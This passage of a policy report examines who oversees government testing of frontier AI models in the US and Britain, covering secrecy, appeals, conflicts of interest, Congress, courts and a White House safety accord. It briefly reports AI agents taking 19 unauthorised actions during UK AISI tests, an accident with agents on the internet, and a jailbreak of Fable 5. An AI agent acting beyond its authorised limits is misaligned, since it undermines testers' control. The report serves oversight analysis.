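Other allies have even less access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten more countries with bodies like UK AISI. The Atomic Energy Act lets American officials share nuclear weapon designs with another country only under a special agreement. Britain has had one since 1958, so the NNSA could in principle discuss its tests of Claude with British weapons experts. It could not discuss them with Japan, which has an AI institute but no such agreement.

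## Who checks the testers

Officials and developers keep secrets from each other, and they tell the public even less. Outsiders therefore need some other way to judge whether the testing is sound and whether officials use the results fairly, and four criteria are useful for this. Developers should be able to learn in advance what standard officials will apply. Officials who restrict a model should state their reasons. Someone who does not answer to the testers should be able to check the evidence. A company or customer harmed by a mistake should have a way to get the decision changed.

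| Test | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Known standard | Classified threshold and unpublished framework | No published pass mark, but detailed descriptions of many tests |
| Stated reasons | None required | Reports on some models and on the institute's own mistakes |
| Independent check | Congress and inspectors general; no outside technical reviewer | Parliament and public auditors; no permanent technical reviewer |
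| Remedy | Negotiation or a difficult lawsuit | A developer can refuse the next test |

### Britain and the United States compared

The American arrangement does badly on all four tests. A developer can decline to hand over a model, but as Breaking Defense (2026) points out, it cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. The agency can presumably run its benchmark on any model it can buy or download. The June order also gives the developer no way to contest the result. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place.

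CAISI used to fill part of this gap with public reports. In June officials told it to pause the reports while agencies carried out the new order, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative, asked the Commerce Department to justify the pause, the reported removal of two CAISI leaders and the disappearance of documents about its agreements with developers (Khanna, 2026).

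In July CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but apart from some comparison scores, these contained little about the American models that officials see before release. In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Informal instructions may leave no record, so even an investigator with full access to the centre's files could miss them.

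Britain needs a remedy less because UK AISI cannot stop a release. The institute also explains itself better. It disclosed the 19 unauthorised actions by agents in its own tests and the set-up error in its hardest range, although both were embarrassing. But it chooses which results to publish. A parliamentary committee can question its director, and the National Audit Office can examine its spending, but neither is equipped to repeat a cyber test. Joint work with CAISI comes closest to an independent technical check, and the American request in September interrupted Britain's part in it for 17 days.

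### The Federation's objection

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The order's wording leaves some doubt about the second power, but most commentators think the director has it. Liu worries that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the authority to catch an error. For example, if the NSA's benchmark contained 50 software flaws and a model had seen the solutions to 20 of them in training, the model would look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI could check for this in ExploitBench by building a private version, but no outsider could do the same for a secret benchmark.

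Liu also objects that officials and developers choose trusted partners without published criteria. By early August roughly 100 organisations had access, according to De Mooy. The Center for American Progress gives a deliberately partisan hypothetical in which officials secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election, but not to its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but without criteria or a public list of partners, the excluded party might never find out.

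The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Contractors run these centres, which do research for the government. They include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which already have secure buildings and cybersecurity staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision, an arrangement modelled on FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise it. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid.

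Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts with the department. However, if an assessor needed ten days to check the NSA's work, that would either use up a third of the 30-day window or make the developer wait longer.

The proposal also makes assessors more independent of developers than of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that the centres depend on federal support and must keep a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors them. The NSA sponsors one of the centres Liu suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. That centre would have the right skills, but it would be checking the work of the agency that funds it.

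Another Federation proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would have the Commerce Department sponsor a new centre. That would separate the assessor from the NSA, but the centre would also help with export controls, which Commerce used against Anthropic. It would be better if a department with no power over releases and little use for hacking tools chose and funded the assessor.

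#### Would publication help attackers?

Hickok (2026) strongly criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If the threshold were published, developers could also tune a model to fall below it, then restore the missing skill with a little extra training after the review.

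The Federation's proposal avoids both problems, because its assessors would have clearances and could examine the benchmark in secret. The criteria for trusted partners would reveal nothing about the NSA's methods, although companies might exaggerate their own importance to meet the criteria.

De Mooy proposes a public trigger, such as a threshold for training computation, which would reveal a little more. Earlier American rules set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers can predict whether they will cross such a threshold, but they can also stay just below it or improve a model with little extra computation after its main training. De Mooy would therefore use it only as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities.

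### Conflicts of interest

The NSA both judges the models and has instructions to promote their use. Three days after the June order, the President issued a memorandum telling national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A low threshold would also bring the NSA more models early, which could tempt it to set the threshold lower than public safety requires. The White House order allows for restrictions on how officials use the models they receive, so the unpublished framework may forbid the NSA to use a test copy in its own operations. A published promise not to do so, with a log that an inspector could read, would give developers and the public some reassurance.

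CAISI and UK AISI need developers to keep supplying models, so they have reason to soften a harsh report or leave it unpublished. Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power for government research would be useful, but it would also make the testers more dependent on a company they test. Recruitment can also create conflicts of interest, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that makes them. In April the administration dropped a plan to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of CAISI, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Excluding everyone with such experience would leave CAISI short of expertise, so it would be more practical to bar new employees from working on their former employer's models for a year or two.

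Developers can also use government testing as advertising. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", a description that does not reveal what the testers found. Anthropic cited CAISI's praise for its safeguards, but CAISI does not appear to have published that praise. De Mooy expects companies to advertise that a model has completed the 30-day review, even though a model can complete it with poor results. CAISI could let companies mention a test only if they also allow it to publish a summary that includes the version tested and the main weaknesses.

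### What Congress can reach

Members of Congress can receive classified information, so secrecy alone need not stop them from checking the NSA. Their efforts in 2026 consisted mostly of letters. Adam Schiff and four other senators wrote on 3 August to ask what standards, legal authority and appeal process govern restrictions on AI models. They also asked how officials record the changes they informally press a developer to make, and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). No reply appears to be public.

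In September Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organised another appeal, a letter asking the President to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). Its 28 signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might withhold some parts, but worried that a framework known only to the largest companies would favour those companies. Smaller developers had already made the same complaint to Fortune (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In October two Democratic senators asked how far industry had influenced the text (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

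Hearings have done little to fill the gap. A House subcommittee heard from security companies, civil-liberties advocates and the Frontier Model Forum in June, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. In August the Center for American Progress was still calling for hearings on the Fable 5 controls and the limited launch of GPT-5.6.

From January 2027, Congress will have more power to demand answers. The Democrats won both chambers in November and hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Committee majorities can issue subpoenas without Republican help, though the administration can contest them in court for months. Passing laws will be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers,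 or 290 votes in a full House.

Most of the bills introduced in 2026 would check developers more than testers. The Frontier Act would require audits and transparency reports from developers (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Another bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI. The board would publish its criteria for choosing cases but could not punish anyone. This might make it suitable for investigating an accident during testing, because staff could speak more freely.

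In June the House Science Committee approved a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, if enacted, would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, but would not by itself protect its staff from pressure over a particular test result.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access before releasing a covered model or substantially changing one. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model or change.

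That deadline would improve on informal pressure with no time limit, but the bill would also give the NSA something close to a veto. A 60-day review would have lasted longer than the 56 days between GPT-5.6's public release and the start of GPT-6 Astra's rollout.

### Inspectors, records and courts

The Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the NSA each have an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside the agency. These officials could examine how staff handled a developer's secrets, or whether anyone changed a test result for political reasons. They are less well placed to judge whether a benchmark measures hacking skill properly. The Secretary of Defense can stop his department's inspector general from pursuing some national-security matters, though he must explain this to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general,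 including the Pentagon's, which may make their successors more cautious.

The Freedom of Information Act still applies under the order, and a court might make agencies release parts of the unclassified framework or correspondence about it, though a requester could wait years. Hickok therefore slightly overstates the problem in writing that the order offers no way to obtain the benchmarking criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests.

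A developer that sues over a restriction also faces obstacles. The June order creates no enforceable rights, and Congress exempted most decisions under the main export-control law from ordinary judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Anthropic might have made a similar claim about Fable 5, but Lutnick withdrew the controls before any court considered such a claim.

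Anthropic won its challenge in California to its supply-chain designation, which shows that a court can protect a developer from retaliation. But the ruling came almost six months after the designation, and few developers could wait that long for permission to release a model.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraint, in which officials stop someone from publishing. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block an article about the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*. It dropped the case six months later, after other publications printed similar information. The episode suggests that a court may accept a restraint when the danger is grave enough, but that the restraint may do little to keep the information secret.

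It is uncertain whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the licensing of encryption exports. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that ruling to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The free-speech argument is weaker for a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation of anything, than for a research paper about the model, or perhaps for what people write with its help.

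If courts treated a release as speech, Congress could probably still require a review, but with safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that film censors had to decide within a short, fixed time and go to court themselves to keep a film off the screen. A judge might apply a looser rule to a security review that concerns what a model can do rather than the opinions in its output. Informal pressure can also violate the First Amendment. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress someone else's speech. A truly voluntary review would raise few of these problems, so whether OpenAI could have refused the request about GPT-5.6 matters legally as well as politically.

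### The White House accord and the Illinois law

Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Each company promised controls that include monitoring its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and checking that they do not break into systems unexpectedly. An internal team and an outside auditor would both test these controls, and a board committee would make sure that the company fixed any problems.

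The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will "aim" to have held the first board committee meeting. The deadline for hiring the auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably use.

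The auditors may find problems that a company's own staff missed, but each company can choose its auditor and could replace one it found too strict. Business Standard notes that the accord provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, so readers may not be able to compare the results. The accord also gives auditors no power to question the NSA's threshold or a minister's decision to restrict a model.

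Illinois has gone further by requiring audits of AI developers by law. A company cannot drop a legal duty as easily as a voluntary promise, and an audit outside federal control could be valuable when developers and the administration are on good terms. But a state cannot regulate federal agencies, and its auditors would normally have no access to classified tests. The Justice Department may also challenge the law in court, since President Trump ordered it in December 2025 to set up a task force to contest state AI laws.

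### What each remedy would have caught

Officials could fix several of these weaknesses without publishing the NSA's benchmark. The remedies would have helped with different failures.

| Remedy | What it would probably have caught or limited | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Publication after seven months | Unsupported claims about Fable 5, from January 2027 | The shutdown while it was happening |
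| Annual public report | The unknown share of CAISI's tests that took place before release | A mistake in a particular test |
| Cleared outside reviewers | The unresolved comparison between Fable 5 and other models | Perhaps Amazon's jailbreak, which earlier testers had missed |
| Seven-day limit on emergency restrictions | The last 12 days of the Fable 5 shutdown, unless officials justified an extension | A badly founded order in its first week |
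| Written reasons and appeal | The poor match between the Fable 5 directive and its legal basis | UK AISI's accident with agents on the internet |

AISI's latest estimate is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by up to seven months, so keeping cyber results secret loses much of its value after that. Officials would still have to withhold unrepaired flaws and nuclear information from a report published then. A report that late is little help to a company whose model is offline, but officials have more reason to check their evidence if they know outsiders will eventually read it.

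De Mooy proposes an annual report on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided. The report would cost little and would show whether reviews were getting longer or restrictions more common. With so few developers, though, readers could often guess which company a figure referred to. The report would also need to count models that developers declined to submit, because leaving them out could hide problems.

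Cleared reviewers could have told officials within days whether Amazon's jailbreak added much to existing tools. They are the best answer to the Federation's objection, provided they can start an inquiry themselves and report to Congress if officials ignore them. Otherwise they could end up like Britain's Huawei board, which published its criticisms but did not get the defects fixed.

A time limit works only if it is short enough. The Fable 5 shutdown and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 both lasted less than 30 days, so a 30-day limit would have changed neither. De Mooy would let a release go ahead when time runs out unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. This protects developers from delays caused by officials' neglect. It could also reward a developer that answered the testers' questions slowly, so the time limit should pause while officials wait for information,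 as it does in the encryption export review.

Written reasons would have helped most in June. Anthropic had asked for more information, and an explanation of what the jailbreak made possible would have given it something to fix or dispute. De Mooy suggests five possible outcomes, ranging from release to restriction under a named law, with an appeal to a different authority. An appeal would probably help developers more than customers, such as a hospital that lost access to Fable 5 but had no part in the dispute. Officials could, with almost no effort, reduce the harm to customers by publishing an unclassified summary on the day of the order.

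The administration could add time limits and written reasons to the framework immediately, since neither requires a new laboratory or more clearances. A later president could remove them just as easily. Congress could make them harder to remove by writing them into the agencies' funding as conditions. A president can veto such conditions only by rejecting the whole spending bill.
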